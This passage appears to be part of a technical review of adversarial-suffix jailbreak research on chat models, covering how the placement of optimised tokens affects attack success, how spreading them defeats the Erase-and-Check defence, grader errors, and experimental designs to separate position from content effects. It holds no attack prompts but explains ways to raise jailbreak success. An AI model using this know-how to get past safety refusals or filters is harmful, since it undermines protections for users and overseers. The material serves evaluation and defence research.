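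Eddoubi and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, so repeating a prompt would have produced the same reply. A small change to the prompt still gives the attacker another chance. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) made 25 random variants of each of 450 harmful requests, and also generated replies by always taking the most probable token. Some variants had a short random string inserted at the front, at the end or somewhere in between, and others had scattered characters changed. Changing characters raised the attack's success rate by at least ten percentage points on nearly all the models. Inserting a string raised it less, in some cases no more than half as much.

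More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly passes 2% of refusals, independently each time, it will pass at least one of 25 refusals 40% of the time. Vega and colleagues therefore counted a request as a success only if the share of compliant replies exceeded a threshold set with the help of human labels. With two attempts, the same grader would wrongly pass at least one refusal about 4% of the time, which is still large enough to explain the one-point rises in the table.

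Reporting the success rate separately for each place would show how much moving a string helps or harms it. The experimenter could also try another string from the same search in the original place, to test whether a second place adds more than a second attempt. If that also raised Vicuna's rate from 83% to 99%, moving the string would have no advantage over trying another one. Testing unoptimised tokens of the same length in both places would show how much of the difference depends on position alone.

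### Transferred strings on Vicuna

The two-attempt problem doesn't explain one of the results in *Beyond Suffixes*. Eddoubi and colleagues also tried each model's strings on the other four models, and reported how many successes the second place added. Each added success is a request on which the string failed in its original place and worked in the other, so the number added is a minimum for the success rate in the other place. For strings optimised at the end and transferred to Vicuna, the rates in per cent were:

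| Model used in the search | Success at end | Minimum success at front |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 25 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15 | 37 |
| Mistral | 19 | 44 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 49 |

All four sets of strings worked more often at the front of the request, although the search had optimised them for the end. The difference was smallest for DeepSeek's strings, at 11 points, which could be chance. For the others, it was at least 22 points.

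Strings optimised at the front of the request and transferred to Vicuna succeeded on 48% to 54% of requests when placed at the front. The front is therefore a favourable position on this model for strings from four sources, wherever they were optimised. This looks like a position effect, and it probably doesn't come from displacing the first token, since the template's opening tokens still precede the string.

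But GCG searches produced all the strings, so they may share content that works on Vicuna. The experiment also didn't test random tokens or requests without a string. If Vicuna answers many of these requests without a string, the strings at the front may not have made it comply, and the strings at the end may have made it refuse more often. None of the other four models showed the same pattern.

### A scan of every insertion point

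An attacker can insert tokens at the front of a prompt, at the end, or in any gap between two tokens. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested all of these positions on 50 AdvBench requests. At each position, they inserted five tokens and optimised them for 100 steps on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They then compared the final losses across positions. A lower loss means the model is more likely to begin the agreeing reply that the attacker wants.

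The place with the lowest loss differed from request to request, and it was never the end. This is good evidence that the end isn't usually the best place for a short search on this model. If each request had 15 equally good insertion points and chance determined which had the lowest loss, there would be about a 3% chance that it was never the end in 50 requests. The results are weaker evidence that each request has its own most vulnerable place, because random differences between searches would also make the lowest-loss place vary.

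The random seed has a large effect on GCG's success rate. When Jeong and colleagues repeated their full-length attack at the end of the prompt with five seeds, the success rate ranged from 44% to 68%. Repeating the scan with new seeds would show whether the same positions still work best.

The same five seeds gave success rates of 70% to 86% when the researchers spread the tokens over several places chosen for each request. Even the worst of these runs beat the best run with the tokens at the end, so seed choice alone doesn't explain the advantage on Llama 2 7B. But with basic GCG, spreading the tokens left the success rate unchanged at 86% on Mistral and 68% on Qwen2.5.

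For other tasks, an attack can work best at the end of the text. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* tested an attack at different positions in film reviews given to a classifier based on Pythia-1.4B. The paper reports success rates of 97% at the end, 58% nine tenths of the way through and 26% at the start. It attributes this to the classifier taking its answer from the last token. In a chat prompt, the last token belongs to the closing template rather than the user's text.

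### Whether the place or the tokens are weak

Jeong and colleagues conclude that the weakness depends more on where tokens are inserted than on which tokens they are. To support this, they measured how much attention the inserted tokens receive from the closing template tokens in the upper half of the model's layers. They did this for every position, before and after the 100 optimisation steps. For most requests, the correlation between the two measurements was between 0.4 and 0.9, so positions that received more attention at the start tended to receive more at the end.

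The strength of this evidence varies a lot between requests. The initial attention accounts for about a sixth (0.4²) to four fifths (0.9²) of the variation in the final attention. For requests at the lower end, most of the variation arises during optimisation, when the tokens change.

Stable attention also doesn't establish that the same positions stay vulnerable. Jeong and colleagues connect the two with a second correlation, in which positions with more attention after optimisation had lower losses. But these two correlations don't guarantee that initial attention correlates with loss. That correlation could be zero even if initial and final attention correlated at 0.7, and final attention and loss at −0.7. The researchers also plotted all three quantities for ten requests and report that the peaks in attention matched the lowest losses, which is more direct support but covers only a fifth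 of the sample.

Every loss in the scan also comes from tokens optimised for the position where they were tested. A low loss at one position may therefore reflect an effect of the position itself or an interaction between the position and the tokens. Telling these apart would require moving the optimised tokens to other positions and putting random tokens in their original position.

Jeong and colleagues ran one test with random tokens. They either spread 20 of them across positions with high attention or put the same 20 at the end, then measured how much Llama 2's prediction of its first token changed. In 100 trials, the most probable first token changed 30% of the time when the tokens were spread out and 6% when they were at the end. The tokens were the same, so the difference comes from their arrangement.

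However, a changed first token doesn't necessarily mean the model is closer to complying. Tokens inserted between words also break up the request, and the model may respond differently because it can no longer process it properly. Spreading the same random tokens over places with low attention would break up the request to a similar degree. If the first token then changed just as often, the choice of places wouldn't matter.

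### Attention as evidence

The correlation between attention and loss agrees with what Ben-Tov and colleagues found for suffixes through knockout and the dominance score. Eddoubi and colleagues found a different pattern when they moved the string. They measured, in successful attacks, how much the reply's tokens attended to the string and to the request. When the string was at the end, the later layers attended more to the string. When it was at the front, most layers attended more to the request, although some of the earlier layers attended more to the string.

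The causal mask may explain this. It lets a string at the front change the vectors of the request's tokens, which the reply then attends to. The string would then influence the reply through the request, but the attention weights would show only that the reply attended to the request. Neither study tested this route. An experimenter could test it with a knockout that blocks attention from the request's tokens to the string and leaves every other connection in place.

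The two sets of results can both be correct because they measure different things. Jeong and colleagues compared positions for the adversarial string and measured attention from the template tokens. Eddoubi and colleagues compared the string with the request and measured attention from the reply. The string can receive more attention in one position than in others and still receive less than the request does. Eddoubi and colleagues also examined only successful attacks, so we don't know whether successful strings at the front receive more attention than failed ones.

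High attention doesn't prove influence either, as attention sinks show. Attention scores may still help an evaluator decide which positions to test first, but a low score isn't a good reason to skip a position.

### From one request to another

The best places in the scan were scattered, which gives little reason to expect the weak place to be similar in every request. If it were, an evaluator could find it once and test it everywhere. Jeong and colleagues tested the idea of shared weak places more directly by pooling attention measurements from 50 requests to choose one set of relative places, such as a third of the way through. They optimised shared tokens for these places on Vicuna, then applied them to 388 other requests.

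These are the success rates on Vicuna for basic GCG and three variants of it, according to the automatic grader:

| Attack | Tokens at end (%) | Tokens at pooled places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 70.1 | 63.4 |
| AttnGCG | 64.4 | 76.8 |
| I-GCG | 81.2 | 79.9 |
| GCG-Hij | 63.7 | 61.3 |

On the model used in the search, the pooled places did better with one attack and worse with three. The averages were 69.8% and 70.4%, so there was practically no benefit. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the pooled places did better with all four attacks, most of all with basic GCG, where success rose from 3.1% to 50.8%. But each arrangement had its own search, which produced different tokens. The large rise may therefore reflect a difference between two strings as much as a difference between places, and testing the strings on 388 requests doesn't separate the two effects.

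The same relative position also falls on different words in different requests. If a request is vulnerable just before its main verb, a rule such as "a third of the way through" would often miss that spot. Researchers could use the scan data to test whether relative position predicts the losses, without running new attacks. They would average the losses at each relative position over 49 requests and check how well this average predicts the losses on the 50th.

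### Graders and defences that depend on position

Moving tokens can affect the grader as well as the model. Jeong and colleagues read the replies that GPT-4 had counted as harmful and rejected those that didn't fulfil the request. For GBDA, another optimisation-based attack, the success rate on Qwen2.5 was 14% by both GPT-4's grading and the human check when the tokens were at the end. Spreading the tokens through the request raised it to 84% by GPT-4's grading but only 34% by the human check.

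Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a grader's errors can differ between attacks and create an apparent difference in strength. Here the likely cause is that breaking up a request leads to more replies that sound compliant but don't do what was asked. An evaluator comparing positions should check a sample of replies from each one by hand, since a single overall error rate would hide differences between positions.

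Position matters for defences too. Jeong and colleagues ran basic GCG against several defences, and the search could continue after a defence had blocked an attempt. The success rates after the human check, in per cent, included:

| Defence | Tokens at end | Tokens spread |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-Check, deleting from the end | 0 | 52 |
| Erase-and-Check, deleting at random places | 24 | 70 |
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 0 |
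| Llama-Guard-3 | 16 | 16 |

Erase-and-Check deletes parts of a prompt and screens what remains for harmful content. Its first version removes up to 20 tokens from the end, so it looks perfect in a test that puts all the adversarial tokens there. Spreading the tokens made no difference to the perplexity filter, which rejects improbable text wherever it occurs, or to Llama-Guard-3, which classifies content as safe or unsafe.

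Training can also make a defence depend on where adversarial text appears in the prompt. Vega and colleagues tested a version of the chat model Zephyr that its developers had trained to resist 20-token GCG suffixes. When they added random suffixes to harmless questions, the model refused more questions as the suffixes grew longer, up to about 25 characters. They suspect that the model had learned to react to meaningless text at the end of a prompt. Putting the same text before the questions would show whether the reaction depends on the text or its position.

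## How to tell a position effect from a content effect

Moving a text from the end of a question to the front changes its position but not its content. To explain a new failure, an experimenter also needs to compare different versions of the text in the same position. Testing every version at every position, which statisticians call a crossed design, gives both comparisons.

### Crossing content with position

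If a string makes a chat model fail, the experimenter should keep its tokens the same when testing it at other positions. If the experimenter keeps searching for a better string at each new position, the tokens change along with the position, and the effects of content and position can't be separated.

Every combination of content and position should use the same held-out test inputs. Otherwise, one combination may get easier inputs than another. The test inputs should be about as long as the ones used in the search.

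The experiment needs at least three versions of the content: the optimised string, the same tokens in shuffled order, and an equal number of random tokens. The shuffled version shows whether the tokens still work in a different order. The Jev suffixes of Liu and colleagues failed when shuffled, but the "who" triggers of Wallace and colleagues kept most of their success. The experimenter should average the success rates of several random strings instead of reporting only the best.

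Tokenisation can spoil the comparison. If the experimenter inserts the string as text, its first letters may merge with the word before it, so the same string may have 20 tokens in one place and 19 in another. Inserting the token IDs directly avoids this.

The positions can be the start, middle and end of the user's message, with the start token and the template left in place. The experimenter should also run the inputs without any insertion to measure how often the model fails anyway. Experiments on images also need a check with off-centre objects, like the one Gu, Tresp and Qin ran.

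Each position needs its own success rate, since counting a success at any position gives the attacker extra attempts. Picking the best position afterwards also inflates the success rate. Suppose a string works on 30% of inputs at each of ten positions, and the experimenter tests each position on a different set of 100 inputs. The best of the ten will score about 37% on average, by luck alone. Using the same inputs at every position usually reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. The experimenter should therefore choose the position on one set of inputs and measure the success rate on another.

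### Two tables with the same highest rate

The two tables below contain invented success rates, in per cent, and leave out the shuffled text to keep the arithmetic short. This is table A:

| Text | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 64 | 28 | 28 |
| Random | 44 | 8 | 8 |

And this is table B:

| Text | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 64 | 4 | 4 |
| Random | 4 | 4 | 4 |

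Someone who tested only the optimised text at the start would report 64% in both cases. To find out where the 64% comes from, write each rate as

rate = grand mean + position effect + content effect + interaction.

In table A, the six rates have a grand mean of 30. The two rates at the start average 54, so the start adds 24 points. The middle and the end each average 18, so each subtracts 12. Optimised text averages 40 and random text 20, so optimised content adds 10 points and random content subtracts 10. Adding the effects to the grand mean predicts a rate of 30 + 24 + 10 = 64 for optimised text at the start, which is exactly the observed rate. The other five predictions are also exact, so there is no interaction between position and content.

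In table B, the grand mean is 14. The start averages 34, which is 20 points above the grand mean, and optimised text averages 24, which is 10 above. The prediction for optimised text at the start is 14 + 20 + 10 = 44. The observed rate is 64, so the remaining 20 points are interaction.

These figures are easy to misread because a single high rate can raise the average for the start, the average for optimised text and the grand mean. In table B, the start has an effect of 20 points, although random text does no better there than anywhere else. A more direct way to measure the interaction is to compare how much each text gains from being at the start rather than in the middle. In table B, optimised text gains 60 points and random text gains none, a difference of 60. In table A, both gain 36, so the difference is zero.

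Real rates would not match this neatly. With 200 inputs per cell, the 95% interval for this difference is about ±12 points in table A and ±8 points in table B, if the cells are treated as independent. So there could be a moderate interaction even if the observed difference is zero. Because the same inputs appear in every cell, resampling whole inputs would give a better interval.

The absence of interaction in table A also depends on measuring effects as differences in percentage points. Placing text at the start multiplies the success rate by 2.3 for optimised text and by 5.5 for random text, so the two factors do interact when effects are measured as ratios. Table B shows an interaction on either scale.

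The results in the two tables need different defences. In table A, if a filter blocks the optimised string, the attacker can still succeed on 44% of inputs by putting any text at the start. The defender therefore has to make the start less vulnerable, for example by putting fixed tokens before the user's text or training the model on inputs with random text in front. Even if that makes the start behave like the middle, the optimised string still works on 28% of inputs, so the defender also has to defend against its content.

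In table B, either recognising the string or keeping it away from the start would cut its success to 4%. But the attacker can search for other tokens that work in the middle, and may find some, as Gu, Tresp and Qin did with patches off the grid. Table B shows only that this string fails in the middle, and it would take a new search to show whether the middle is safe.

### Position numbers, neighbours and distance

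Even a clear position effect can have several causes. Moving a string from the start to the end changes its position numbers, its neighbours, the earlier tokens it can attend to, and its distance from the reply. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) traces the effects of order to a transformer's position encoding and causal mask.

Adding neutral text can separate some of these changes. Placing it before both the request and the string raises their position numbers but keeps the string's nearest neighbours and its distance from the reply the same. Placing it after the string increases the string's distance from the reply without changing its position numbers. Neither test isolates position completely, because the model also attends to the neutral text.

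An experimenter can change the position numbers without adding words or otherwise changing the text. Sinha and colleagues did this with whole sentences, but it is also possible to renumber only one part of a prompt. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried this on a retrieval task in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. The model did much worse when the right pair was in the middle of the list.

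Giving a middle pair the position numbers of the last pair raised accuracy somewhat, but rarely to the level of a pair actually at the start or end. Giving a pair near the end the first pair's numbers lowered accuracy. Yu and colleagues then kept the position numbers unchanged and altered the causal mask in the early layers so that the correct pair's tokens could attend only to one another and to the first token of the prompt. Accuracy rose wherever the pair was, and a middle pair received nearly as much attention as a pair at the start.

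An experimenter who changed only the position numbers would have missed most of this effect. The causal mask gives tokens information about their position, and their vectors carry it to later layers. In another test, lowering the position numbers of tokens 400 to 600 by 200 barely changed the dimensions that track position, but preventing those tokens from attending to the first 400 changed these dimensions a lot.

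But the changed mask also keeps the other 49 pairs from mixing into the right pair's vectors, so the improvement could come partly from cleaner content. A more specific intervention supports the positional explanation. Yu and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from dimension 213 of one pair's vectors in layers 15 to 20. That pair then received more attention than the first pair, even when it was the wrong pair.

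*The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) examines whether models treat everything in the system prompt, the developer's part of a chat prompt, as privileged instructions. The researchers placed ordinary text before the key instruction, then replaced that text with "empty" tokens, and finally shifted the position numbers. They concluded that the models privilege only the tokens nearest the start. If they had used only ordinary text, the meaning of the added words could have caused the models' failure to privilege the key instruction. That is much less likely with empty tokens or shifted position numbers.

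### Splitting a hidden state into four parts

The arithmetic of tables A and B also works on hidden states, the vectors that a model computes for each token at each layer. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, write the hidden state of the token at position t in text c as

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t).

They calculate the parts by averaging:

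- μ is the average of h(c, t) over all texts and positions.
- pos(t) is the average at position t over all texts, minus μ.
- ctx(c) is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ.
- resid(c, t) is the remainder.

This is a two-way analysis of variance with vectors instead of percentages. The global mean μ corresponds to the 30 in table A, pos(t) to the 24 for the start, and ctx(c) to the 10 for optimised content.

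Song and Zhong applied the split to 6,400 texts per model. These results for web pages are averages over the layers. The relative size compares the largest singular value of the position parts with that of the hidden states after subtracting μ. The overlap measures how far the position and context parts point in the same directions, with 0 for none:

| Model | Position encoding | Relative size of position part | Dimensions of position part | Overlap with context |
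|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned | 0.84 | 11.4 | 0.05 |
| BERT | Learned | 0.78 | 12.5 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.30 | 10.2 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 0.14 | 9.4 | 0.19 |

(ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens.)

In every model, the position parts occupy about ten dimensions, compared with the full 768 in GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 2. They change gradually from one position to the next and trace a smooth curve, often a spiral. A similar curve appeared when Song and Zhong gave BLOOM random tokens, so the curve doesn't depend on meaningful text. The context parts form clusters by document or topic.

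The position part is much larger in the two models with learned position embeddings. We would expect this in models that add position vectors to their input, though the four models also differ in size and training. These sizes are averages over layers, which differ widely. In GPT-2, the relative size is above 0.98 in the first half of the network and 0.08 in the last layer.

Song and Zhong describe position and context as nearly orthogonal, meaning their directions are almost unrelated. They put the overlap of random directions at about 0.1. The overlap between position and context is below that in GPT-2 and BERT but above it in BLOOM and Llama 2, reaching 0.32 for Llama 2 on Wikipedia text. Especially for rotary models, the split separates position from context less cleanly than "orthogonal" suggests.

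The split extends an earlier calculation for learned position embeddings, which breaks the attention score into four terms, but only in the first layer. Song and Zhong get four similar terms in every layer by combining ctx(c) and resid(c, t) into one non-positional part. They used these terms to study induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has already seen. The position-to-position term accounted for most of the pattern when a head attended to neighbouring tokens, and the term without position did when it attended to an identical earlier token.

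The remainder matters most for an attack. Because ctx(c) is an average over a whole text, it captures the topic. Anything specific to a single token ends up in the remainder, as does any interaction between content and position. Song and Zhong note that the remainder isn't negligible but leave its study to later work. If an attack resembles table B, most of what makes it work could be in the remainder.

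The measurements also leave out the first token because it attracts so much attention. This makes the curves easier to read but excludes the attention sink, one of the most likely sources of a position effect.

If every sampled chat prompt has the same template token in third place, averaging over the prompts includes that token's content in pos(3), so the label "position" is wrong. The method works best at positions where many different tokens occur.

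### Removing the position part

A large position part may still have little influence on the output, so the next step is to change that part and see whether the output changes. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li et al., 2024) does this to study why models fail on texts longer than those they were trained on. In that paper, the positional vector is the average hidden state at a position, which equals μ + pos(t) in Song and Zhong's notation, and the semantic vector is the rest of the hidden state.

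They removed different components from the value vectors of the first four tokens, then measured perplexity:

| Model | Unchanged | Without positional vector | Without pos(t), keeping μ | Without semantic vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, no position encoding | 7.56 | >1,000 | >1,000 | 8.20 |
| TinyLlama, rotary | 6.06 | 12.28 | >1,000 | 6.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.74 | 17.20 | >1,000 | 17.6 |
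| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 9.51 | 217.13 | 8.09 |

In the TinyLlama models, which have about a billion parameters, the positional vectors of the first four tokens matter far more than their semantic vectors. The same changes to tokens 4 to 256 had a comparatively small effect. In Llama 3 8B, removing the semantic vectors did as much damage as removing the positional ones. Dong and colleagues conclude that larger models depend more on semantic information.

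In the three rotary models, removing only pos(t) did far more harm than removing pos(t) and μ together. Attention sinks, which normally have very short value vectors, may explain this. Removing both may leave a sink's value vector short, while removing only pos(t) leaves μ, the average value vector, which is much longer. Every head that relies on the sink then adds μ to other tokens. Removing the value vectors altogether raised the rotary TinyLlama's perplexity only to 11.98, which fits this explanation. But it raised perplexity above 1,000 in the version without position encoding, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

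The effect of removing one part therefore depends on which other parts remain. In Llama 3, the position part looks essential when μ is kept, but about as important as the semantic part when μ is also removed.

Dong and colleagues also removed the positional vectors from queries and keys. Attention to the first tokens then dropped sharply, so the attention sink depends on these vectors. That is plausible even for rotary models, since the first token's vector is nearly the same in every text and averaging across texts preserves it.

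### A proposed test on an attack

Replacing the position part is safer than removing it, because the vector keeps roughly its usual size. Dong and colleagues did this in the TinyLlama without position encoding, which had trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. From the fifth token on, they subtracted each token's positional vector at the fourth layer and added one interpolated from the range seen in training. On texts twice as long as those in training, perplexity fell from above 1,000 to 15.58. On texts of the training length, it rose from 11.92 to 13.54.

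They measured perplexity on ordinary text. The following test, which applies the same idea to an attack, is a proposal and has no results yet. Suppose a string works at the start of the user's message and often fails in the middle. The experimenter leaves it in the middle and changes the hidden state of each of its tokens to

h − pos(s) + pos(t),

where s is the token's present position and t is the position it would have at the start. The text, the neighbours and the distance from the reply stay the same. Unlike activation patching, this swap keeps the token's content and changes only an average taken over unrelated texts.

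If the attack in table A depends on the position part, the success rate in the middle should rise from 28% towards 64% for the optimised string and from 8% towards 44% for random text. In table B, only the optimised string should improve. The experimenter should also do the reverse swap, giving a string at the start the position part of the middle, which should lower the success rate.

Any large change to hidden states can stop an attack by disrupting the model. The experimenter can control for this by adding a random vector of the same length as the change and by checking that the model still answers harmless questions normally. The averages should come from varied prompts that are not used in the test. They should cover only the positions of the user's message, because the template tokens are the same in every prompt.

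A failed swap wouldn't rule out a position effect, because the rotary angles would still be those of the middle position and the causal mask would still give information about the real position. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the replaced vectors faded in later layers. The experimenter could try the swap at several layers, but should choose the best layer on separate data, as with the best position.

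### Heads that follow the text and heads that don't

Another test applies to single attention heads. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, call a head positional if its attention scores depend only on where the tokens are, and symbolic if the scores depend only on which tokens they are. They divide a prompt into blocks, swap two blocks, and compare the average attention each place receives from the last token before and after the swap.

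Suppose one block has an average weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The head behaved positionally if the weights stay in the same places after the swap, and symbolically if the 0.8 moves with its text. Let v be the pair of weights before the swap, u the same pair in reverse order, and v′ the pair after the swap. The positional score is the cosine similarity of v′ and v, and the symbolic score is that of v′ and u. In this example, a perfectly positional head has a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of 0.47, and a perfectly symbolic head has the reverse.

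Both scores are high when a head's attention weights are nearly equal. For example, a head with fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4 has a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of 0.92. Urrutia and colleagues proved that a head can be both positional and symbolic only if its attention is uniform, so two high scores indicate a head that hardly distinguishes between the blocks.

In one test, a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model received prompts with 256 names and the colour each person likes, followed by a question about one of them. Early layers had more positional heads and late layers more symbolic ones. Symbolic behaviour dominated when the question was about the first name, and gradually gave way to positional behaviour for names nearer the end. A head's scores therefore describe its behaviour on particular prompts, so an experimenter would need to measure them again on attacked prompts.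 *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) averages the same scores over a set of inputs.

If a head still attends to an adversarial string after the string is moved, the string's content probably attracts the attention. If the head attends to the end of the prompt regardless of the text there, an attacker benefits from putting the string at the end. To confirm either explanation, the experimenter has to block or change the head's output and see whether the attack fails.

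### Removing tokens and following gradients

An experimenter can test which tokens in a string matter by removing them one at a time. But deleting a token also shortens the string, moves every later token by one place and creates a new pair of neighbours. If success falls from 64% to 10% without the seventh token, the drop may come from these changes rather than from losing that token's content. Replacing the token with a neutral one, or using attention knockout, keeps the positions intact.

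Removing one token at a time can miss tokens that have the same effect. If either of two words in a trigger is enough for the attack to work, removing one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. When the attack needs both words, removing either one stops it, so each appears responsible for the whole effect. Removing pairs of tokens reveals these cases, but a 20-token string has 190 pairs to test.

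Gradient attribution is faster because one backward pass gives a score for every token. Let s be the quantity to explain, such as the log-odds of a wrong answer, and let g be the gradient of s with respect to a token's input vector z. A common attribution score is the dot product g · z, which estimates how much s would fall if z were set to zero.

The estimate assumes that s changes linearly all the way to zero, which is rarely true in a deep network. It can also fail when an attack works very well. If the model gives the wrong answer with 99.75% probability, a small change in the log-odds changes that probability by only 0.0025 times as much. Gradients of the probability are then close to zero for every token, including the ones that cause the error. Using gradients of the log-odds instead avoids this problem.

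In a model with learned position embeddings, z is the sum of a token embedding x and a position embedding p. The gradient g is the same for both, so we can't tell from a high score for the token whether its content or its position matters. We can split the score into g · x and g · p, but either part can be high just because its embedding has a few very large values. Luo and colleagues' measure of which dimensions carry position has the same problem. The split isn't possible with rotary encoding, which has no p.

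Gradient scores are therefore most useful for choosing which tokens to replace or move in a real test, much as Wallace and colleagues used gradients only to shortlist trigger words.
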